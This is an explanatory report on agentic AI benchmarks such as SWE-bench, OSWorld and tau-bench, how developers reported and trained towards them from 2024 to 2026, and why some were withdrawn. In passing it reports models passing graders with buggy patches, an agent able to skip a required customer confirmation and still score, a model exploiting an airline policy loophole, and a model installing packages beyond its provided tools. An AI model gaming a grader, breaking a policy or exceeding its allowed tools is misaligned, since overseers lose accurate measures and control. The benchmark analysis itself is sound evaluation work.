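# How frontier AI developers raised and reported their scores on SWE-bench, OSWorld and task-horizon benchmarks, 2024–2026

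## What do SWE-bench, OSWorld, tau-bench and METR's time horizon measure?

An agentic benchmark is a fixed set of tasks in which an AI model takes many steps, using tools, and is graded on the result. Between 2024 and 2026, AI companies repeatedly cited three of these benchmarks, SWE-bench, OSWorld and tau-bench, when they announced new models. They also cited the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. SWE-bench consists of software problems to fix, OSWorld of routine tasks on a desktop computer, and tau-bench of customer-service conversations. The time horizon summarises results on many software tasks as a length of time. All four measures relate to autonomous work, which a model does without a person steering each step. But the tasks and the rules for success differ so much that 70% on one benchmark means something quite different from 70% on another.

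In older tests of language models, the model receives a question and writes one answer, which a program or a person compares with a key. In an agentic benchmark, the model runs a command or clicks a button, receives the result, and uses it to pick the next action, perhaps dozens of times, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The grading also differs. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the database.

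A language model only produces text, so it needs software to turn that text into actions. This software, called a scaffold (or a harness in some sources), also gives the model prompts, tools, memory and limits. A score on an agentic benchmark therefore always measures a model and a scaffold together. A rollout is one complete attempt at one task. The grader, which can be a program, a test suite or a person, determines whether the attempt succeeded.

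A model's results can vary between attempts at the same task, and evaluators often run each task several times. The usual headline figure is pass@1, the share of tasks the model solves in a single attempt, averaged over attempts if there are several. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) added a stricter figure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), for jobs such as customer service, where a business needs the same result every time. It is the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

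To estimate pass^k, evaluators run a task n times, count the c successes, and calculate the fraction of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. This is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Six successes in eight runs give a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%. By contrast, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the same eight runs give a pass@2 of 27/28, or 96%. Pass^k is averaged over tasks, so it also depends on how an agent's successes are spread among them. An agent with a pass@1 of 50% has a pass^8 of 50% if it always solves the same half of the tasks, but only 0.4% if it has an even chance on every task.

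### A SWE-bench task from issue to grade

SWE-bench draws its tasks from GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs or request features there by opening an "issue". A developer may respond with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. To build the benchmark, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, the small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Then they ran those tests with and without each change and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

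OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from sympy, a Python library for algebra. The issue is titled "kernS: 'kern' referenced before assignment". In it, the user pasted a few lines of code that pass (2*x)/(x-1) to a function named kernS, along with the resulting error, which occurs because the function tries to use a variable that has no value yet. The model receives this text and the sympy repository as it stood before the fix. The pasted lines show which module kernS comes from and which statement crashed. This narrows the search a good deal, since the benchmark's codebases average 438,000 lines, but the model still has to work out why the variable has no value at that point.

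What the model can do next depends on the scaffold. Epoch AI, a research institute, documents its own runs on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, and its set-up is fairly representative of recent ones. The model works in a bare Linux environment with a command line and file-editing tools, and takes one action at a time. For the sympy bug, it might search for kernS, open the file, reproduce the error, change a few lines and try again. Epoch cuts off the network and deletes the repository's history after the issue, because that history contains the human fix. It also limits the model to two million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, not counting text re-read from a cache.

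The 2023 experiments had none of this. Jimenez and colleagues gave each model the issue and some files picked out by a search program, and the model had to write its fix in one go. Claude 2, the best of the models they first tested, solved 1.96% of the tasks. The benchmark specifies the problem and how the fix is graded, but almost nothing about how the model produces the fix.

The model submits a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. The grader applies it to the old code and runs two groups of tests, both hidden from the model. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. In the sympy task, the new test checks that kernS turns "(2*x)/(x-1)" into the matching algebraic expression without crashing. The pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, passed before and after the human fix, and they must still pass with the model's patch to show that it hasn't broken something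 else they cover. The median SWE-bench task has 51 of these. The model gets no credit for a task if any test in either group fails.

The grader does not compare the model's patch with the gold patch, the human-written change that originally fixed the issue. A model can therefore get full marks for a solution the developers never thought of. It can also get full marks for a patch that passes the available tests but introduces a bug they do not cover. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) give this risk as a reason why scores may be too high.

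### How OpenAI chose the 500 Verified tasks

Hidden tests are unfair if they check for something that the issue never mentions. One task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, required the code to issue a warning in the exact words that developers had chosen in a pull request discussion the model cannot see. OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench contained many such tasks and underestimated what models could do. It worked with the benchmark's creators to have 93 developers who knew Python review the benchmark.

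The developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen problems, with three of them rating each problem independently. They rated, from 0 to 3, how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI was deliberately strict and used the worst of the three ratings, so a 2 or higher from one reviewer on either question was enough to remove a problem. Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the problems for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions, with some overlap, and OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample. From the roughly 540 that remained, it kept as many of the longer problems as it could and chose the rest at random to reach 500. It released these as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, although the reviewers had missed some faulty tasks.

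Most of the resulting tasks are small. According to Brand and Denain's review for Epoch AI, the annotators estimated that 39% of the tasks would take an engineer who knows the codebase under 15 minutes, and another 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour. They put only three of the 500 tasks above four hours. Bug fixes make up 87% of the set, and nearly half of the tasks come from the web framework Django. The time estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" issues, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But four issues is a very small sample, and it is unclear how well those engineers knew the code.

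A high score on Verified is good evidence that a model, in its scaffold, can find and fix small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects. It is much weaker evidence that the model can design a new system or work from the vague requests engineers often get from colleagues. The screening removed vague issues to make grading fair.

### An OSWorld task

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues) takes its tasks from forum questions, tutorials and how-to videos about everyday programs, such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice suite, the image editor GIMP and an e-mail client. The agent works in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, running Ubuntu Linux.

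In one OSWorld task, the user wants a bookkeeping spreadsheet updated with recent transactions from a folder. A set-up script places the spreadsheet and images of receipts on the desktop and opens the spreadsheet, so the agent starts with work already in progress. The agent has to read the receipts and enter the amounts. It receives the instruction and a view of the screen, which can be a screenshot, a text list of the on-screen elements, or both. After each mouse or keyboard action, such as a click at given coordinates, it receives the new state of the screen. When it has finished, it issues the command DONE, and a script retrieves the spreadsheet and compares the relevant cells with a correct copy.

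Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different evaluation scripts to suit the tasks. If the task is to delete Amazon's saved cookies, the script reads the browser's cookie data and checks that none from amazon.com remain. All the scripts grade only the final state, so an agent loses no points for reaching it by an unusual route. Thirty tasks are impossible by design, for instance because the program lacks the requested feature, and on these the agent gets credit for issuing the command FAIL.

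The full OSWorld set has 369 tasks. Eight of them depend on Google Drive and often fail to load. On the *OSWorld* project page, the maintainers allow evaluators to leave these out, so many results refer to 361 tasks. The maintainers overhauled the tasks in July 2025 under the name OSWorld-Verified and released a successor, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026, so a score is hard to interpret unless the version is given.

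Model developers often compare their OSWorld results with the human baseline of 72.4%. That baseline comes from computer-science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the particular programs before. They took a median of 112 seconds per task. A model that scores above 72.4% has therefore outperformed capable newcomers on short tasks in unfamiliar software, but the comparison doesn't show how it would perform against someone who uses that software every day.

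### How much of OSWorld is pointing and clicking?

OSWorld tasks are short in steps as well as in minutes. Epoch AI's review of the benchmark draws on a count by Abhyankar and colleagues of the fewest clicks, text entries and key presses each task requires. The median is six, and about 12% of tasks need more than 20. A typical six-step task is to fill the background layer of a picture already open in GIMP with green. One of the rare long tasks, at 104 steps, is to mark a set of multiple-choice exam papers and enter the scores in a spreadsheet.

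Agents can also do many OSWorld tasks partly or entirely without the graphical interface. Epoch found that about 15% need only a terminal, the window where a user types commands. Some of these are clearly meant to be done there, such as a request to force a frozen program to quit from the command line. In a further 30%, the agent can replace much of the intended clicking with typed commands and short Python scripts. In one task, for example, the agent must fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this by hand or with a menu, but an agent can find out which file is open and edit it with a few lines of code. Epoch saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for handling spreadsheets even though its scaffold included no tool for running code. These percentages rest on judgement. One Epoch author classified every task, a second checked a random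 sample, and the published shares reflect how often the two agreed.

OSWorld scores usually appear under the label "computer use", and Anthropic describes computer-use agents as working through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes rather than through code. By that definition, nearly half of OSWorld can reward a different skill, and a model that gets better at writing scripts may score higher without getting better at handling a screen. One can fairly reply that the terminal is part of a computer, and that someone who wants the cells filled will not care how it happened. The distinction starts to matter when the work is in a program with no command line and no file that a script can open, because the score may then overstate the model's ability.

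Scripts are unlikely to account for the whole rise in scores, however. Epoch AI reports that the best scores rose from under 10% to almost 70%, a gain of about 60 points, while scriptable tasks make up about 45% of the set. Some of the gain must have come from tasks that need the graphical interface, unless corrections to the tasks account for the difference. Epoch AI attributes much of the progress to better computer use, but it also found many instructions so vague that guessing the user's intention was the hardest part. The analysis's two authors could not agree on whether "align the first textbox" on a slide meant moving the box or the text inside it. About a tenth of the tasks rely on live websites, so their difficulty can change from month to month.

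### tau-bench and the time horizon

In SWE-bench and OSWorld, the model gets the whole request at the start. Tau-bench, by Yao and colleagues at the AI company Sierra, tests whether an agent can find out what a customer wants through conversation while following an employer's rules. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. A second language model plays the customer, using instructions that the agent never sees. The agent has the company's rules as a written policy, and tools for looking up and changing records in the company's database.

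Mei Davis, one of the shop's customers, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. Her instructions are to choose whichever option saves more money and to ask for both amounts. They also describe her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent has to find the order, apply the rule, work out the two sums, explain the choice and then register the return of the bottle.

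When the conversation ends, a program checks the database and the agent's messages. The database must be identical to the one correct final state, here with the bottle marked for return and nothing else changed, and the messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. If either check fails, the agent scores zero on the task. Because the conversation can take any course, the method only works if each customer's instructions lead to a single right outcome. Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected those with low success rates for ambiguities.

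Comparing databases is quick and doesn't depend on a grader's judgment, but it misses anything that doesn't change the database. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could register the return without asking Davis to confirm, against the policy, and still pass. The comparison can also fail an agent that served the customer well. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did. τ²-bench adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). *J-tau* (2026) explains that the agent may have to talk someone through fixing a mobile phone and cannot do it itself.

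METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, for which METR's statistical estimate of the model's chance of success is 50%. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works unaided for two hours.

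## How did these scores become headline numbers in model releases?

Claude 2 scored 1.96% on SWE-bench in 2023, which was too low for most companies to advertise but left a lot of room for improvement. Start-ups selling coding agents soon began to advertise higher scores. In March 2024, Cognition introduced Devin as an AI software engineer and supported the description with a SWE-bench score. A company like this did not need to have trained the best language model. It could build better software around an existing model and cite a public benchmark as evidence that the combination was worth paying for.

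The large developers followed within the year. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. In October, Anthropic announced an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with results on SWE-bench Verified (programming), tau-bench (customer service) and OSWorld (desktop computer use). In 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the benchmark had become "a standard metric reported in frontier model releases".

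### Why developers chose these tests

One reason, according to OpenAI, is that tracking and forecasting how well models do software engineering on their own is an important part of its Preparedness Framework. The framework is a set of rules for deciding which potentially dangerous abilities to test for and what safeguards a model needs before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* said that a faulty test can distort OpenAI's case that a model is safe to release and lead the company to set the wrong research priorities.

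A safety framework explains why a company runs a test, but not why the company puts the result at the top of an announcement or why companies with different frameworks picked the same tests. The rest of the explanation is inference, partly supported by developers' remarks.

Automatic grading probably mattered a good deal in 2024, when companies wanted a number for every release. A test suite can grade hundreds of patches overnight without anyone reading them, so a company can run SWE-bench on one candidate model after another. For OpenAI's GDPval, by contrast, professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge each answer as a whole. OpenAI considers this a better way to measure real ability but calls it "resource-intensive".

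Low starting scores also made the tests attractive. If the best model solves 2% of the tasks, the next can plausibly solve several times as many, and a chart of the two will look dramatic. Developers have said little about room for improvement as a reason for adopting a test, but running out of it is a documented reason for leaving one. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, attributes the later move away from SWE-bench Verified to models approaching the ceiling of the older benchmarks.

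The tests also resemble work that companies already pay people to do, so a score is easy to use as a sales argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, presents OSWorld results alongside a list of chores the model can take over, involving online forms, customer records and the user's calendar. A high score on a mathematics exam would be harder to connect to these chores. The layout suggests that OpenAI expected customers to make the connection, although the company does not say so.

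Finally, companies may also report these scores out of habit. Once several have published a SWE-bench score, a release without one makes readers wonder what the score was. A benchmark that everyone reports is useful to buyers for that reason alone, whatever its merits as a test. This would help to explain why SWE-bench Verified stayed in announcements long after people began finding faults in it, but it is the hardest of these explanations to check.

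### Record scores on SWE-bench and OSWorld

According to OpenAI, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and CodingFleet (2026), a company that offers access to many models and tracks their scores, lists it at 93.9%. That figure is second-hand and deserves less trust than OpenAI's.

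OSWorld's history is easier to follow from July 2025 on, because the benchmark's maintainers keep a workbook of results they have verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the workbook, with the step limit and number of runs behind each score. The OSWorld rows below show each new record by a model working from the screen alone, and leave out systems that add a separate framework around the model or let it act by writing code.

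| Date | Benchmark | Model and developer | Score | Setting | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | SWE-bench, full set | Claude 2, Anthropic | 1.96% | One answer, no tools | Jimenez and colleagues |
| About August 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Best published by any developer | 74.9% | Not stated | OpenAI |
| By February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Best published by any developer | 80.9% | Not stated | OpenAI |
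| June 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Fable 5, Anthropic | 93.9% (second-hand) | Not stated | CodingFleet |
| 28 July 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic | 43.9% | 50 steps, 1 run | Yutori |
| 1 October 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | OpenCUA-72B, University of Hong Kong and Moonshot AI | 45.0% | 100 steps, 3 runs | Yutori |
| 14 October 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | UI-TARS-2, ByteDance | 53.1% | 100 steps, 1 run | Yutori |
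| 31 October 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic | 62.9% | 100 steps, 1 run | Yutori |
| 31 January 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI | 63.3% | 100 steps, 1 run | Yutori |
| 8 March 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic | 72.1% | 100 steps, 1 run | Yutori |
| 20 April 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Holo3-35B-A3B, H Company | 80.4% | 100 steps, 2 runs | Yutori |
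| 9 July 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Muse Spark 1.1, Meta | 80.7% | 100 steps, 1 run | Yutori |
| 1 August 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5, Anthropic | 86.0% | 100 steps, 1 run | Yutori |

The OSWorld dates are those of the workbook entries, which can appear weeks after a model's release. Claude Fable 5's verified score appeared almost eight weeks after its release. At launch, Anthropic had published its own figures of 85.0% for Fable 5 and 83.4% for its earlier Claude Opus 4.8, according to CodingFleet's copy of the table. In June 2026, the record in Anthropic's announcement was therefore several points higher than the one in the workbook. Fable 5's verified score was eventually slightly higher than Anthropic's figure.

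The workbook lacks some developers' newest models. As of August 2026, the only OpenAI models it listed on their own were o3 and an early computer-use model, with top scores of 23.0% and 31.3%, and no Google model was listed that way. Companies published later results for OpenAI and Google models in their announcements. Anthropic's comparison table in June, for example, listed GPT-5.5 at 78.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.2%.

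Some of the records were set by margins too small to mean much. Kimi K2.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.4 percentage points, or one or two tasks out of 361, and each model had a single run. Muse Spark 1.1 beat Holo3 by 0.3 points, while Holo3's two runs had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. But scores clearly rose overall. In about a year, the best verified score for a model working from the screen almost doubled, and in April 2026 it passed the human baseline of 72.4%, which students had set on the original version of the tasks.

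Systems with a framework around the model got there sooner. In December 2025 the company Simular reached 72.6% with Agent S3, which made ten attempts and selected among them. By July 2026 a framework from the company Intelligence Indeed led the full leaderboard at 90.2%, with an agent that could write code as well as click.

Chinese developers took up OSWorld as readily as American ones. ByteDance or Moonshot AI set three of the nine OSWorld records in the table, one of them jointly with the University of Hong Kong. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 5.0% in July 2025, and its Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 73.3% ten months later. Moonshot's scores rose from 10.3% with the small Kimi-VL to 73.1% with Kimi K2.6 over a similar period. MiniMax reached 75.2% in June 2026, the best verified result for a Chinese model on its own.

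The list also includes companies that few people abroad associate with AI research. Meituan, best known for food delivery, entered a model called EvoCUA that scored 56.7%, and the computer maker Lenovo entered both a model and a framework. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University submitted a model with only nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which reached 48.0% in September 2025 with the help of code. A verified place on a board that also lists Anthropic probably helps a smaller or less familiar developer more than a score in its own announcement, which may partly explain why so many Chinese entries appear there.

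### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and it asked other developers to stop too. Progress on the benchmark had slowed, and the company had reviewed whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It found faulty tests in many of the failed tasks and signs that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark.

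OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, at least until something better existed, and had already been reporting scores on it for some months. The data company Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro on the same principle as the original, but with longer tasks. The 731 tasks in the public set cover Go, TypeScript and JavaScript as well as Python. CAIS also moved its public dashboard of model scores to SWE-bench Pro.

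Developers' early scores on Pro seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement. Anthropic reported 51.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, while OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's later table for the release of Fable 5, as CodingFleet reproduces it, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2% and Fable 5 at 80.3%. The best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% in the first results to 80.3% eight months later.

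A gain of 57 points in eight months could mean that models had improved greatly, that the test was easier to beat than it looked, or both. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro much as it had audited SWE-bench Verified, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. On 8 July 2026, it withdrew its recommendation of Pro, four and a half months after making it. Verified had been in use for a year and a half before OpenAI abandoned it.

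The timing was convenient for OpenAI. A month earlier, Anthropic had published a table showing its own model at 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. Nothing OpenAI has published settles whether it lost faith in the test because a competitor had taken a long lead. Still, its February announcement said that it first noticed the contamination of SWE-bench Verified in its own model, GPT-5.2. For the July audit, it had five experienced engineers review each suspect task. The 731 tasks are public, so other researchers can inspect them and dispute the verdicts, whatever OpenAI's motive was.

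OpenAI did not name a successor this time. It traced much of the trouble to the method SWE-bench had introduced of turning old issues and pull requests into test questions. Developers wrote those texts for each other, often in the middle of a long discussion, and wrote the accompanying tests to check one particular change. OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically to test models. Such benchmarks would lack one of SWE-bench's original attractions, thousands of ready-made tasks that nobody had to be paid to invent.

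### The tests behind the releases of November 2026

By the second withdrawal, announcements had already begun to cite a wider range of tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, names Frontier-Bench and GDPval-AA in its opening lines. In September, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra with charts for five tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model works through a command line, and AutomationBench, which consists of business workflows. Further down, OpenAI reported both the score and the time per task on OSWorld 2.0, the new and longer version of OSWorld. Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

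Three large American developers released new models within ten days in November. Anthropic came first, on 9 November, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Its main coding result was Fable 5.2's score of 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 65.5%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2% and Fable 5.2's predecessor at 56.3%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The technology site TecAdmin (2026) also reports a score of 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic also published its AutomationBench result, where Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, behind Carbon at 53.9%.

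Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with completed projects rather than benchmark scores. They include the design of three working electronic devices and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. Hindustan Times describes another project, in which the model coordinated over 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced an operating system that starts up on a laptop. Projects of this size provide evidence about long tasks that a 15-minute bug fix cannot. But Anthropic chose which ones to publish, and readers can't tell how many others failed, whereas a benchmark score shows the share of tasks the model completed.

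Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October for a small group of security specialists. The announcement, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), recommended the model for cybersecurity and long tasks. Google released it generally on 10 November, in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). Most of the scores Google stressed in October came from security tests. Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, which tests finding flaws in real software, 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests exploiting them, and 71% on CWE-bench, which tests repairing them. Google switched off the model's safety restrictions for all three tests, as Mediasat's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful AI model* (2026) points out, so the scores are for a version that ordinary customers do not get.

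Google's other leading number was 59 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at that time put Carbon just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*. The company Artificial Analysis calculates this composite score from a range of tests. Tau-bench also became part of such composites. By the summer of 2026 it had largely disappeared from the top of announcements, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the Fable 5 release from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the telecom tasks of τ²-bench among the components of the index.

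OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens by promising better results from fewer tokens, and the company reported a cost alongside nearly all the scores that the press picked up. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, OpenAI put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the two scores cover slightly different sets of tasks, because the leaderboard had excluded nine of Fable's 122. On Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments, OpenAI says that Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable at about a sixth of the cost.

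In November, OpenAI reported that Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five of five attempts. The benchmark asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports. Like tau-bench's pass^k, this measure gives credit only when the model succeeds on every attempt, which is a harder standard than the single-attempt scores that made SWE-bench famous.

With so many tests in use, a record can be short-lived. Anthropic announced a record 74.6% for Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific research tasks, and listed GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%. Eight days later OpenAI claimed the record for GPT-6.2 Astra with a score nine points above GPT-6 Astra's, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports. If both companies used the same score for GPT-6 Astra, the new record was about 77%.

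The tests also change faster than they used to. SWE-bench Verified kept the same 500 tasks for a year and a half. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 88.0% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In September its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to TechSpot. The two scores come from different versions of the test, so the drop does not mean the newer model was worse. By November, developers were using version 4.1. Google reported 57% on it for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, its fast and inexpensive model, compared with 18.2% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. Frequent revision keeps scores from reaching the maximum and leaves less time for models to be trained on a benchmark's answers. But it also means people can't plot two years of scores as a single trend, as they did with SWE-bench Verified.

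More of the tests now belong to companies that sell models. OpenAI owns GDPval and LifeVal, a collection of everyday tasks, and Cognition owns FrontierCode. Cognition, which had introduced Devin with a SWE-bench score in 2024, released its own model, SWE-2.1, on 24 November 2026. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) begins with charts for FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.1. Cognition had trained the model from Moonshot's Kimi K3, and it included the newer Kimi K3.1 in the comparison. On FrontierCode, SWE-2.1 scored 41.3% and Kimi K3.1 scored 19.9%. On Terminal-Bench, which Cognition does not own, SWE-2.1 scored 50.0% and Kimi K3.1 scored 59.7%. Which model looks better at coding therefore depends on which chart a customer sees. The tests may reward different skills, or Cognition may have trained its model, on purpose or not, towards the kind of work its own benchmark contains.

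## How do developers train models towards these benchmarks?

A SWE-bench task contains a starting state, a request and an automatic grader. A training exercise needs the same three things, so developers who can produce more of these tasks can use them to train models as well as test them. Developers call such a package a reinforcement-learning environment, meaning a simulated workplace with tasks and a grader whose results serve as the reward in training. From late 2024 on, universities and companies published sets of thousands of training tasks, and a market developed for private ones.

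### The training loop

To train a model, developers first turn raw material, such as public code repositories or a set of desktop programs, into tasks. For a coding task, they install an old version of a project in a container (an isolated software environment that a program can copy and restart), describe a problem with the code, and attach tests that only a working fix will pass. According to *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a stable reward requires correctly installed dependencies, tests that give the same result every time, and a description that matches what the tests check. If the description and the tests disagree, training penalises the model for correct work.

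The model then attempts the tasks. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer-use project in which the model makes eight attempts at each of 32 tasks per round. The grader scores every attempt, and the training program compares each score with the average for that task. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The program then adjusts the model to make the actions in the successful attempts slightly more likely and those in the failed attempts slightly less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from them and the computing time is wasted.

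Developers therefore work hard to get the difficulty of training tasks right. Lv and colleagues keep a running estimate p of the model's success rate on each task and weight the task by exp(−(p − 0.5)² / 0.125). A task the model solves half the time has a weight of 1, and one it solves 10% or 90% of the time has a weight of 0.28. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, report similar rules of thumb from people in the industry, who want the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

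During training, the developer periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and runs it on a benchmark. If the checkpoint does badly on spreadsheets, for example, the developer can add spreadsheet tasks to the training mix. Lv and colleagues automated part of this adjustment. When their model failed a task, their software looked for the step where the model first went wrong and built easier tasks from parts of the failed one. When the model succeeded, the software chained similar tasks into a harder one. Adding these tasks raised the model's OSWorld score from 64.6% to 68.7%.

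Hill-climbing means repeating this cycle and keeping whatever raises a chosen score. In its report on the model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) describes its whole approach to development as building a "hill-climbing machine". The phrase also covers early decisions about a model's basic training, and it alone doesn't show that Microsoft was trying to raise scores on public benchmarks.

### Training on the test, training on look-alikes, and selection

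A benchmark can influence a model in three ways, and they have different consequences for the score.

A developer may train on the test tasks themselves, either deliberately or accidentally because the solutions were in text collected from the internet. The model can then reproduce fixes it has seen, so the score no longer shows whether it could have found them on its own.

Look-alike tasks use different bugs and projects from the benchmark's but keep its format: a Python repository, one issue and a hidden test suite. A model trained on them still has to solve unseen problems in the benchmark, but it has practised that type of problem, so its score may overstate its skill at other kinds of programming.

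In selection, the developer uses benchmark scores to decide which checkpoint to release or which training data to keep. This requires no training on anything that resembles the benchmark. But the choice partly reflects luck on the benchmark's tasks, so the published score tends to be a little too high.

The published projects below avoid the test tasks, or try to. Their training tasks are look-alikes, and some also used the benchmark for selection.

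### SWE-Gym and SWE-smith

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, used SWE-bench's own script to extract tasks from the GitHub repositories of 11 Python projects that SWE-bench does not use. They spent about 200 hours manually getting old versions of the projects to run, and ended up with 2,438 tasks. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt some of these tasks and kept 491 successful attempts. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to imitate these attempts. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

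This method trains a model to imitate stronger ones, which is simpler than the reinforcement learning described above. Some of what the model learned was quite basic, such as getting stuck less often. Before training, it got stuck repeating the same action in 29.4% of the Verified tasks. Pan and colleagues also trained the resulting model on its own attempts in the same scaffold, but it didn't improve further.

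In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) installed a current, working version of each project and added bugs to it, instead of looking for old bugs and rebuilding the software around them. A language model rewrote functions or inserted mistakes, and a simple program deleted loops or changed operators. The researchers also combined several bugs into one task and had a language model undo past pull requests. They kept only changes that made at least one existing test fail, and a language model wrote an issue for each one. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects, again without the 12 in SWE-bench, for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. After training on 5,016 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 40.2% on Verified, up from 6.8%.

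A larger training set and a better teacher account for some of the lead over SWE-Gym. To control for both, Yang and colleagues also trained the model on only 500 successful attempts by the two older teachers, and it scored 28.2%. That is still about eight points above SWE-Gym's result, although the scaffold also differed.

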